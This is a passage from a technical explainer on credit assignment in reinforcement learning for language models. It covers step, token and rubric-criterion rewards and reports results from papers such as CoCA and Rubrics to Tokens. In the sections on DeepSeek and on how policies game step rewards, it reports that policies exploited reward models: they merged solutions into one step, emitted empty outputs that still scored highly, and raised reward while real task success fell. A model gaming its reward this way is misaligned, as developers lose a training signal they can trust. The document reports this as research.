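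The result is surprising because the fitted function could give one step too much reward and the next too little, and still get the total right. Such errors are limited when different solutions pass through the same state. Suppose some solutions reach 5x = 6x − 14 by route A and others by route B, and then finish by route C or D. If A–C and B–C succeed while A–D and B–D fail, the totals alone show that D is at fault. The only errors that leave all four totals correct are those that move the same amount of reward from both beginnings to both endings, and these are harmless because they don't change how A compares with B or C with D.

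In a language model, however, the state is normally the whole text so far, so solutions that begin differently never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their theory to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. When tokens are the actions, coverage of single states is essentially coverage of whole outputs. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten steps, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to write the complete output, so C is at least 1,024, whereas it could stay near 2 if solutions shared states.

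The theorem still holds in that case, and learning from step rewards has the same coverage problem. But when both guarantees contain such a large number, we can't tell much from their similarity about which method would learn faster from ten thousand solutions. In practice a reward model can treat similar lines in different solutions alike, which probably helps a great deal, but this isn't included in C.

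The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and that the outcome reward is exactly the sum of the step rewards. It therefore compares giving the same reward information at the end with giving it at each step. It doesn't apply when human labelers mark steps as wrong in a solution that reached the right answer by luck, because the final-answer reward is not the sum of those labels. It also doesn't cover training in which the policy keeps generating new outputs to learn from, as in PPO and GRPO. Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work.

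They conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties". They may well be right, but developers have to work with those limited algorithms. GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't fit step rewards or estimate values within an output, so step labels may help it even if a better algorithm wouldn't need them.

In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also study step rewards that developers estimate from continuations. They prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward. For text, this is shaping with that policy's value function as the potential. The Q-function, which here is the chance of success after a step, doesn't have this property. They construct a case in which training on it loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

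The fraction problem shows how a similar failure can arise. If the reward for each line were the chance of success after it, the total for the failed solution in the table would be 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0, or 2.8. The total for a correct two-line solution, with chances of 0.60 and 1, would be only 1.6. If the rewards are instead the changes in chance, the totals are −0.25 for the failed solution and +0.75 for the correct one. A score that is good for finding errors in a finished solution can therefore be a bad reward if the algorithm just adds it up.

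### How current methods estimate credit

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose credit assignment methods and 13 contribute related tools. It sorts them by the size of the unit that gets credit, from single tokens to whole agents, and by how they calculate the credit. The main approaches would treat a line such as 5x = 6x − 14 differently.

Sampling methods have the policy continue from a given line many times and count the successes. VinePPO does this for tokens, while SPO does it for longer segments to save computation. Math-Shepherd uses the same method to produce training labels, marking a step as correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. Methods with a learned value function, including ordinary PPO, replace the sampling with a prediction. This takes less computation for each output, but the result is only as accurate as the prediction.

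Game-theoretic methods treat the parts of an output as members of a team. SCAR uses Shapley values, which give each part its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could join the team. The credits add up to the total reward. Calculating them exactly requires a score for every subset of the parts, which means 64 scores for a solution with six lines and over a billion for one with 30. SCAR therefore estimates the values from a sample of the subsets.

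Another group of methods uses an existing model to assign credit. RED estimates how much each token contributed to the score of an ordinary reward model. Other methods use a language model to criticise the intermediate steps, or they measure how much information each step adds about the answer.

Zhang argues that process reward models, which score each step, are a form of credit assignment because they divide up the final reward. This is true of Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from final answers. It is less true of a model trained on human labels, because people can reject a step in a solution that earned the full reward. A language model used as a critic can also add new information, but it can introduce new mistakes too.

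The survey also points out that credit is defined only relative to a specified alternative. The line x = 7 loses the whole reward compared with x = 14, but loses nothing compared with another wrong answer, such as x = −14. An advantage compares the line with the mixture of continuations the policy would produce, so the same line can deserve different credit as the policy improves. Zhang requires researchers making a firm causal claim to restore the state before the step, try both alternatives and treat everything afterwards in the same way. Scores from judges and process reward models are only proxies until someone checks them against such a test.

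For a single written answer, restoring the state mostly means giving the model the same text again, though this can introduce small differences. Restoring the state is harder for agents, which use tools and change things outside the text. Zhang cites a set-up for programming tasks in which an agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With one reward at the end, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. The developer needs to find both the turn that mattered and the tokens that mattered within it.

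## Experiments with rewards for sentences, steps and spans

In the slides, Dou claims that fine-grained evaluation improves credit assignment, then describes a paper by Wu and colleagues and two papers on mathematics. The paper by Wu and colleagues and one of the mathematics papers describe training a policy on the finer judgements. In the other mathematics paper, Lightman and colleagues used them only to choose among finished solutions. Later researchers have tried rewards for single words and phrases.

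### Sentence rewards against toxicity

In Wu and colleagues' detoxification experiment, the sentence-level and holistic versions differ almost only in where the reward is given, because the sentence rewards add up to the holistic reward apart from a constant. The policy was GPT-2 large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and outputs were limited to 48 tokens, or about two or three sentences. They trained each version three times and averaged the results. To measure toxicity, they sampled four continuations of each test prompt, kept the highest Perspective score, and averaged these scores over the prompts.

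| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and a low value usually means the text is fluent. Sentence rewards lowered toxicity by 0.111 and hardly affected fluency. The holistic reward lowered toxicity by 0.062 and made the text less fluent. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards.

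The lighter penalty in the sentence-reward runs can't explain this result on its own, because it should have made the text less fluent, and the text was both more fluent and less toxic. The smaller λ may have contributed.

Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the experiment can't show whether a policy learned to write toxic text that Perspective misses. The outputs were also very short, and assigning credit from a holistic reward is much easier over 48 tokens than over several pages.

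### Three rewards for long answers

The question-answering experiment also changed the judgements. Wu and colleagues combined the scores for relevance, facts and completeness into a reward for each token:

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ]

- Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j of output y, written in reply to prompt x.
- wₖ is the weight of that reward model: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.
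- Tⱼᵏ is the position of the segment's last token. The factor 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so only the last token of a segment receives its score.
- π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it.

In the answer about boiling water, the last token of the false first sentence gets a reward of −0.2, and the last token of the answer gets 1.1. The penalty then slightly changes every token's reward.

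The policy was T5-large, which also has fewer than a billion parameters. It first learned to imitate human answers to 1,000 questions. Wu and colleagues then trained one version with the three reward models and another with a preference reward model, again three times each. People compared the answers to 200 test questions.

| Comparison | Fine-grained version better | Tie | Other version better |
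|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, against the preference version | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |
| Completeness, against the preference version | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Completeness, against imitation of human answers to all the training questions | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |

The difference in overall quality is 61 answers against 49. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The advantage in completeness over the preference version, 39 answers against 19, is much less likely to be due to chance. Annotators also found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained version's answers.

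Relevance hardly improved. The relevance reward model detected no error in 51.3% of sentence parts both before reinforcement learning and after training with the three rewards, and in 48.2% after training on preferences. Without the relevance reward, however, the policy copied so much from the source passages that its answers became about 76% longer.

The preference reward model was a weak baseline, since it did little better than guessing. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that training on three specific judgements works better than training on one poor general judgement.

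### Correct answers and correct steps

In mathematics, a policy can improve its final answers without improving its reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Their trace error is the share, among solutions with a correct final answer, that contain at least one wrong step.

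In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A policy trained on final answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues trained policies by expert iteration, which doesn't calculate advantages. The policy writes many solutions, a rule selects some of them, and the policy learns to imitate the selection. They compared three rules:

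- Keep a solution if its final answer is right.
- Write 96 solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score from a reward model trained on final answers.
- Write 96 versions of the next step, keep the one that scores highest under a reward model trained on human step labels, and continue from there.

All three policies in the table started from the same model, which had learned to imitate human solutions.

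| Selection rule | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, best of 96 | Trace error, best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Correct final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Reward model trained on outcomes | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

For the last two columns, a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions at test time. This selection improved the answers far more than the extra training did, and it nearly removed the differences between the policies. On a single attempt, the policy trained with step labels did worse than the one trained with the outcome reward model. The trace errors are too uncertain to rank. The last trace error ranges from 0.5% if both human raters must find an error to 7.1% if one is enough.

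Differences other than the type of label confound this comparison. The step model was trained on 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions, while the outcome model was trained on 96 solutions to each training problem. The step model also began as a copy of the outcome model, and the two rules search for good solutions in different ways.

The outcome model had also learned to assess steps. Its predictions matched 85% of the human step labels but only 77% of the final-answer labels it was trained to predict. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer.

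This helps to explain another result. Policies that started from five worked examples and trained only on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, even when a reward model chose among their solutions. Selecting the training solutions with the outcome model reduced the error to 5.5%. A learned judge can therefore improve the steps without any step labels, although both figures are rough because the raters disagreed.

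Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In a controlled comparison, they trained small reward models on identical solutions, all labelled by a large reward model. They trained one version on the location of the first mistake, and another only on whether there was a mistake. Over three training runs, the version trained on locations was clearly better at choosing from 500 solutions. This is good evidence that step labels help an evaluator learn.

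The large step model, built from GPT-4, chose correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model. The two large models were trained on different data, which may account for some of the difference.

### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects developed, summarises their reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that using a model to give process rewards "inevitably leads to reward hacking" (also called reward gaming),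 and that the reward model needs retraining.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, using GRPO with rules that checked the answer and the format, so every token in an output got the same advantage. This is very crude credit assignment, since Zhang reports that R1's outputs averaged about 23,000 tokens on a set of competition problems. The training still worked, but it took a lot of computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or roughly 100,000 GPU hours.

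This success shows that step rewards aren't necessary for learning to reason when a program can check the answers, though good step rewards might still have helped or saved computation. Reward gaming wasn't specific to step rewards. DeepSeek's researchers also saw it with a reward model for helpfulness, where the score rose while performance on complex reasoning fell. R1-Zero's training avoided any learned judge, whether fine-grained or holistic.

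### How policies game step rewards

Later experiments support DeepSeek's worry about gaming. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a process reward model on 10,000 attempts by an agent, then trained the agent on its rewards. The process reward kept rising, but the share of tasks the agent completed peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this kind of failure to too little training data and to the agent moving away from the behaviour the reward model learned from. Its method therefore trains a new reward model after each round, which takes more computation.

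A policy can also game step rewards, because it decides how to divide its text into steps. *Stop Summation* (2025), the paper that introduced PURE, describes a policy that learned to put everything into one step because the algorithm subtracted a baseline at every step. Suppose two solutions each have a total reward of 1 and the baseline is 0.2. If one has six steps, its result is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. If the other has one step, its result is 0.8. The policy could therefore raise its advantage by deleting line breaks, which left the reward model with no separate steps to judge.

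In that case the fault was in the algorithm, but a reward model can also misjudge strange outputs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on rewards from two process reward models. When the reward model had been trained on step labels, the policy learned to give empty or meaningless outputs that still scored highly. The policy also exploited the reward model trained without step labels, but much later, by writing a single step and stopping.

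The researchers then kept the solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset but replaced the human labels with labels from the unsupervised model. A reward model trained on this data no longer rewarded trivial outputs. However, the policy still controlled the line breaks, and it gamed the reward by writing the whole solution as one long step.

PURE's remedy is to add rewards from checking final answers. This makes training more stable, but it can still collapse. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365 even though the policy also received rewards for correct answers.

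Process reward models may also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues used. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

Another approach is to keep updating the step rewards without new step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from final-answer labels and updates its reward model on the policy's latest outputs. These updates address the drift between the policy and the reward model. Like a value function, though, PRIME learns only from outcomes.

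### Rewards for words in a translation

Errors in a translation often have clear locations, even though a translation has no obvious steps. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) start from the problem in the medicine leaflet, that two translations can have the same score but very different errors. They used xCOMET, a learned metric that marks errors and rates each as minor, major or critical. In the token version, each token's reward depended on whether it was part of an error and, if so, how severe the error was. In the sentence version, the policy got one score calculated from the same marked errors.

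They trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and two language models, Tower with about seven billion and Gemma with about nine billion. All three had first been trained to imitate human translations. The table gives scores from COMET22, a related metric that compares a translation with a human reference.

| Policy and test | Imitation only | Sentence reward | Token rewards |
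|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English to German (2018) | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, German to English (2018) | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB, English to French | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French to English | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| NLLB, English to German (2024) | 65.20 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| Tower, English to German (2024) | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| Gemma, English to German (2024) | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

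Token rewards gave the best result in every row. But for NLLB's translations between English and French, a metric that compares strings of letters fell by more than six points with token rewards. Ramos and colleagues' significance tests compare translations, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The gain also depended on the rewards the researchers assigned to each level of severity. They gave 8 to a correct token, 4 to a minor error, 2 to a major error and 1 to a critical error. When they instead used weights based on MQM (0, −1, −5 and −25), the English-to-French score was 85.97, slightly below imitation alone. The sentence version, which appears to use xCOMET's standard MQM formula, scored 86.08. Rewarding tokens rather than whole sentences therefore seems to have brought no benefit when both versions used standard weights.

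Ramos and colleagues think their own weights worked better because the values change gradually. But they also tried −1, −2, −4 and −8, which change just as gradually, and scored only 85.90. The sign of the rewards may matter more. A longer translation can collect more reward if every token's reward is positive, and a shorter one loses less if every token's reward is negative. Some of the advantage of token rewards could therefore come from their effect on length.

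The benefit of token rewards also depended on the algorithm. In English to French translation, they beat the sentence reward by 1.09 points with PPO but by only 0.17 with REINFORCE. If token rewards mainly substituted for a value model, one would expect a larger gain with REINFORCE, which doesn't have one.

Human judgements were mixed. Two professional translators rated 200 of NLLB's German translations from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 61.5 with token rewards and 62.2 with xCOMET's ordinary sentence score as the reward, so they didn't reflect the gain in the automatic metrics. On the 2024 test, which had longer texts, people gave Tower's translations an average of 82.6 with token rewards, 2.3 points more than with the sentence score. The gain was larger for longer texts, as one would expect if token rewards help with credit assignment.

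### Spans marked by a language model

Outside translation, few tasks have a trained metric that marks errors, but a general language model can mark phrases in almost any text. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a description of the task, three examples and the policy's output, and asked it which phrases helped or hurt. In a task about writing positive film reviews, tokens in positive phrases got +1 and tokens in negative phrases got −1. They multiplied these rewards by 0.2 and kept the usual reward for the whole text, given at its end.

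In one set-up, GPT-3.5 criticised the outputs of GPT-2 large. In the other, Llama 2 7B was both the policy and the critic. The baseline was PPO with only the holistic reward.

On detoxification, adding the critic's rewards to the holistic reward lowered the average toxicity score for the most toxic of 25 continuations by Llama 2 from 0.276 to 0.176. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 12.5% to 3.7%. With GPT-2 large, the method scored 0.050 on Wu and colleagues' measure of toxicity, compared with 0.081 for their sentence rewards. The figures for the sentence rewards match those Wu and colleagues published, so Cao and colleagues probably didn't retrain that version under their own conditions.

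To test whether the critic's choice of phrases mattered, Cao and colleagues assigned rewards to about the same share of tokens at random. This gave no improvement over the holistic reward. They conclude that the method works because the critic assigns credit accurately.

The test supports a weaker conclusion, that frequent rewards don't help if they are arbitrary. Random rewards lose the critic's information about both where the toxic phrases are and how toxic the whole output is. Training on the critic's rewards alone also worked better than training on Perspective's holistic score, so the critic may have provided a better training signal regardless of where the rewards were placed. Moving all of its rewards to the last token would separate the effect of their placement from the effect of their overall quality.

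The summarisation results depend on the measure. With GPT-2 large as the policy, summaries scored 3.88 on a model of human preferences when training included the critic's rewards and 3.25 when it did not, but the same preference model had supplied the holistic reward in training. Adding the critic's rewards lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human summaries, from 22.1 to 20.2, though Cao and colleagues consider ROUGE unreliable for this task. For coverage, coherence and factual accuracy, five human raters who judged 200 samples preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the critic.

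### The cost of finer rewards

Step labels from people are expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of them on 75,000 solutions. They estimate that choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labels because annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous.

Detailed feedback can be as quick to collect as other kinds. In a study by Wu and colleagues, workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, the same time they took to compare four answers. Writing a full answer took them about 15 minutes.

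Math-Shepherd replaces human labels with computation. Labelling 800,000 steps with eight continuations each would require 6.4 million continuations. Developers can also use tree search, in which the policy generates several next steps and several more after each of those. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the computation required rises steeply as the tree gets deeper and wider. Limiting the tree's size saves computation but makes the resulting solutions less varied.

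The extra computation during training depends on what scores the text. Sentence rewards from Perspective need a query for every sentence, but Wu and colleagues' three reward models for question answering added only about 1% to the training time. Ramos and colleagues found that xCOMET takes nearly 400 times as long per token as BLEU, but most of that extra time comes from using a learned metric, and the sentence reward needs xCOMET too.

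A fair test of efficiency has to count the critic's computation as well as the policy's. Cao and colleagues did this for detoxification with Llama 2, using a critic as large as the policy. For the same total number of arithmetic operations, the policy trained with the critic's rewards was less toxic than the one trained on the holistic reward alone.

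## Assigning the credit of each rubric criterion to tokens

A verdict on a rubric criterion usually applies to a whole response, whereas a translation error can be located in the text. For example, an LLM judge may return "no" for an entire medical answer because it doesn't explain when to see a doctor. The simplest way to train on such verdicts is to use their sum as a holistic reward. In 2026, several research groups tried to identify which tokens each verdict is about.

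### Training on the sum of a checklist

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sums of this kind to train a policy on questions in medicine and science. They collected about 20,000 questions in each field. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

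In the version that the researchers call explicit, the reward for an answer is

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls have positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer meets only the essential and pitfall criteria, the reward is 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. GRPO then uses this number as the outcome reward and gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

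In the implicit version, the judge reads all the criteria but returns a single holistic rating from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a judge that rated answers without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

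The researchers also trained policies on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other prompts from it. They used the implicit version for all three rubrics in the table.

| What the judge had | Score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
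| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In this table, the weakest rubric version from Gunjal and colleagues outperforms rating against a reference answer by a negligible 0.3 points, though they write that it does so significantly. The larger gain came from writing the rubric with a reference answer at hand, so much of a rubric's benefit may come from the information in that answer.

A single rating can't be divided among the criteria afterwards, so methods that give each criterion its own credit have to start from the explicit version, even though it did slightly worse here.

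### A graded reward for a search agent

GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all get the same reward. A sum of criteria produces fewer of these ties than a pass-or-fail reward, even when every token gets the same credit. With a pass-or-fail reward, if each output passes with probability p, a group of eight ties with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for a hard prompt with p = 0.1.

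Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured this for an agent that rewrites a user's question before a search system looks for documents. They trained only the rewriter, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: a rewrite should keep the question's meaning, keep its names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed. A judge scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the reward combines these scores with a measure of how well the search went.

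| Reward | Groups with a learning signal | Answer found in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The rubric hardly changed the share of groups with a learning signal, so its benefit must have come mainly from what the criteria measured. Two LLM judges that weren't used in training and didn't see the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher, averaging about 0.755 out of 1 compared with 0.743. The rubric-trained agent beat the pass-or-fail version by six points, but the user's original question by only two.

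Bansal and colleagues call their reward dense, and Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as dense feedback. In the search experiment, "dense" means that the score can take many values, but every token of a rewritten question gets the same advantage.

### What the sum erases

Suppose a developer trains a policy to simplify the grocery sentence, using two equally weighted criteria. The output must present 17.1% as the rate at which prices are rising, and it must not claim a cause that the original doesn't claim. The policy writes two outputs. In the first, prices rise at a record rate of 17.1% "due to" general inflation, so it meets only the first criterion. In the second, the cost of groceries rises "to a record 17.1%", and "amid" replaces "due to", so it meets only the second criterion.

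Both outputs score 0.5, the group's average, so both have an advantage of 0. GRPO makes no change to the model, although the judge found one good phrase and one bad phrase in each output.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, show how to recover what the sum erases. They give output i a separate credit for each criterion j:

Aᵢⱼ = sⱼ(zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ) / S

- sⱼ is the number of points the criterion is worth, and S is the sum of all the positive points in the rubric.
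- zᵢⱼ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.
- z̄ⱼ is the share of outputs in the group that meet it.

If each criterion is worth one point, an output earns 1 × (1 − 0.5)/2 = +0.25 for each criterion it meets and −0.25 for each one it fails.

| | Correct rate | No added cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second output | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

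An output's credits add up to its ordinary advantage if the algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. A criterion's credit often has the opposite sign to the output's total advantage. During training, this was true of at least one criterion in up to 54.6% of the medical outputs and 50.4% of the scientific ones.

Uniform advantages are still right on average, however, so training can recover this information over many outputs. Suppose the policy writes four kinds of output equally often: those that meet both criteria, neither, only the first, or only the second. Their advantages are +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The correct wording of the rate occurs in the outputs that meet both criteria and in those that meet only the first, so its average advantage is +0.25, which equals the credit for the first criterion alone. A method that assigns credit to tokens has to locate that credit accurately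 enough to learn faster than this averaging does.

### A model that predicts which tokens matter

*Rubrics to Tokens* (April 2026) deals with instructions that have several requirements, such as a format, a word to avoid and a claim to include. Its method, RTT, uses a second model, called a relevance discriminator, to find the tokens that each requirement concerns.

To train the discriminator, the researchers had a strong language model mark the relevant passages in outputs that met a requirement and in outputs that failed it. To produce the failures, a language model either changed a good output just enough to break the requirement or wrote an output without seeing the requirement. The researchers trained the discriminator from a base model with three or four billion parameters.

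During reinforcement learning, RTT computes the advantages as follows.

1. The discriminator reads the instruction, one criterion and an output, and gives every token a relevance between 0 and 1.
2. The algorithm multiplies each relevance by +1 if the output meets the criterion and by −1 if it doesn't.
3. It normalises these values within the output, by subtracting their average over the output's tokens and dividing by their standard deviation.
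4. It averages the results over all the criteria to get a token advantage, and adds half of this to the output's ordinary GRPO advantage.

An output of ten tokens might fail a criterion because of two of them. If the discriminator gives those two a relevance of 1 and the others 0, the values after the second step are −1 for the two faulty tokens and 0 for the other eight. These values have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so normalisation gives the faulty tokens −2 and the others +0.5.

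These numbers add up to zero, as they always do after this step, so the token advantage only moves credit around within an output. The method keeps the ordinary advantage as well because the token advantage can't show whether one output is better than another. The eight irrelevant tokens also get a small reward, even though they didn't contribute to the failure. When an output meets a criterion, its irrelevant tokens get a small penalty instead.

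The alternative, normalising over the tokens of all the outputs in a group, gives longer outputs more weight. Normalising within each output did better in 20 of 21 comparisons across three policies.

On average, the share of prompts for which the output met every requirement was 2.5 points higher with RTT than with the strongest training method that used holistic rewards. When the share of satisfied criteria was the only reward, training of Llama 3.2 3B became unstable, and its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 70.6 to 68.2. Adding token advantages prevented this collapse and raised the score to 74.5. Running the discriminator increased computation by 8.5%.

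To test whether the discriminator's choice of tokens matters, the researchers replaced its output with random numbers. The policy in this table is Qwen3-4B, and its whole output gets a reward of 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.4 | 31.0 | 56.1 |
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 |
| Uniform | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 |
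| Discriminator trained on simpler labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 |
| Full discriminator | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 |

On IFEval, random weights left the policy 13 points worse than before training. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, they scored the same as uniform weights. The IFBench scores are consistent with a test of 294 prompts. If that is the test's size, the full discriminator beat uniform weights by only five prompts, so the IFBench results are weak evidence either way.

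Random weights add noise as well as removing information. After normalisation they are as large as real ones, so training rewards and penalises tokens at random, which hurts performance on IFEval and MulDimIF. Uniform weights are a better baseline, and compared with them, finding the right tokens adds about two points on each test.

### Spreading signed credit over tokens

CoCA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts with the signed credit for each criterion, such as the −0.25 for adding a cause. It then uses the policy itself, instead of a separate discriminator, to decide which tokens should get most of that credit.

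After the policy writes an output, the software runs the policy over the same text again with a line added to the prompt asking it to satisfy the criterion. This gives a second set of probabilities for the next token at each position. If the criterion is that the output must not introduce new causes, the probabilities should change a lot just before "due to", where "amid" becomes more likely, and very little in the middle of "supply chain".

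CoCA measures the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, this is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from m. It is 0 when p and q are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The weight of token t for criterion j is then

ωⱼₜ = T · exp(βdⱼₜ) / Σᵤ exp(βdⱼᵤ)

Here dⱼₜ is the divergence at that token, T is the number of tokens in the output, and the sum runs over all of them. The setting β controls how strongly the credit concentrates, and Zhu and colleagues used 5 for medicine and 3 for science. The weights average 1, so they redistribute a criterion's credit without changing its average or its sign. A token's final advantage is the sum of its credits over all the criteria:

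Âₜ = Σⱼ Aⱼωⱼₜ

Suppose the first grocery output has 30 tokens. For the criterion about causes, the divergence is 0.3 at the two tokens of "due to" and 0 elsewhere. For the criterion about the rate, it is 0.3 at two tokens that express the rate and 0 elsewhere. With β = 5, the two relevant tokens for each criterion get a weight of 3.64 and the others get 0.81. Each token of "due to" then gets an advantage of −0.25 × 3.64 + 0.25 × 0.81, or about −0.71. The two tokens that express the rate each get about +0.71, and the remaining 26 get 0. Under ordinary GRPO, all 30 tokens would get 0.

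The credit is only mildly concentrated on the relevant tokens. In this example, 24% of a criterion's credit goes to its two relevant tokens, compared with 7% if every token had the same weight. The rest is spread over the other 28 tokens, and it cancels out here only because the two criteria have opposite signs.

To save computation, CoCA does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits in each output and spreads the credit of the others evenly. Using all the criteria would have added 0.5 points in medicine and 0.3 in science. A training step took 3.8% longer than in standard rubric training.

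### Results of CoCA

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, separately for medicine and science, and tested it on seven benchmarks. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge in both training and testing.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3 |
| Standard rubric training (uniform weights) | 60.3 |
| CoRT | 60.7 |
| CoCA | 64.5 |
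| CoCA, one set of weights for all criteria | 61.7 |
| CoCA, weights shuffled among tokens | 53.1 |

CoCA and standard rubric training use the same judge and verdicts, and an output's tokens have the same average advantage under both. The 4.2-point difference between them therefore comes from how the credit is distributed among the tokens. Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment could not isolate this effect, because the judgements and their placement changed together.

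The shuffled version keeps all of an output's weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens. It scored below the untrained model, so training with misplaced credit can be worse than not training. As with the random weights in *Rubrics to Tokens*, this comparison measures the harm from noise.

The version with one set of weights for all criteria spreads only the total advantage, so it can't reward one phrase and penalise another in the same output. It gained 1.4 of the 4.2 points, and keeping the criteria separate added the other 2.8. CoRT, an earlier method, has the same limitation. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, CoRT compares the probabilities of an output's tokens with and without the rubric and uses the comparison to weight the output's single advantage, so both grocery outputs would still get 0 on every token.

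In medicine, CoCA's policy met 46.3% of the criteria that the untrained model had failed, compared with 36.7% after standard training. It failed 8.6% of the criteria that the untrained model had met, compared with 10.8% after standard training.

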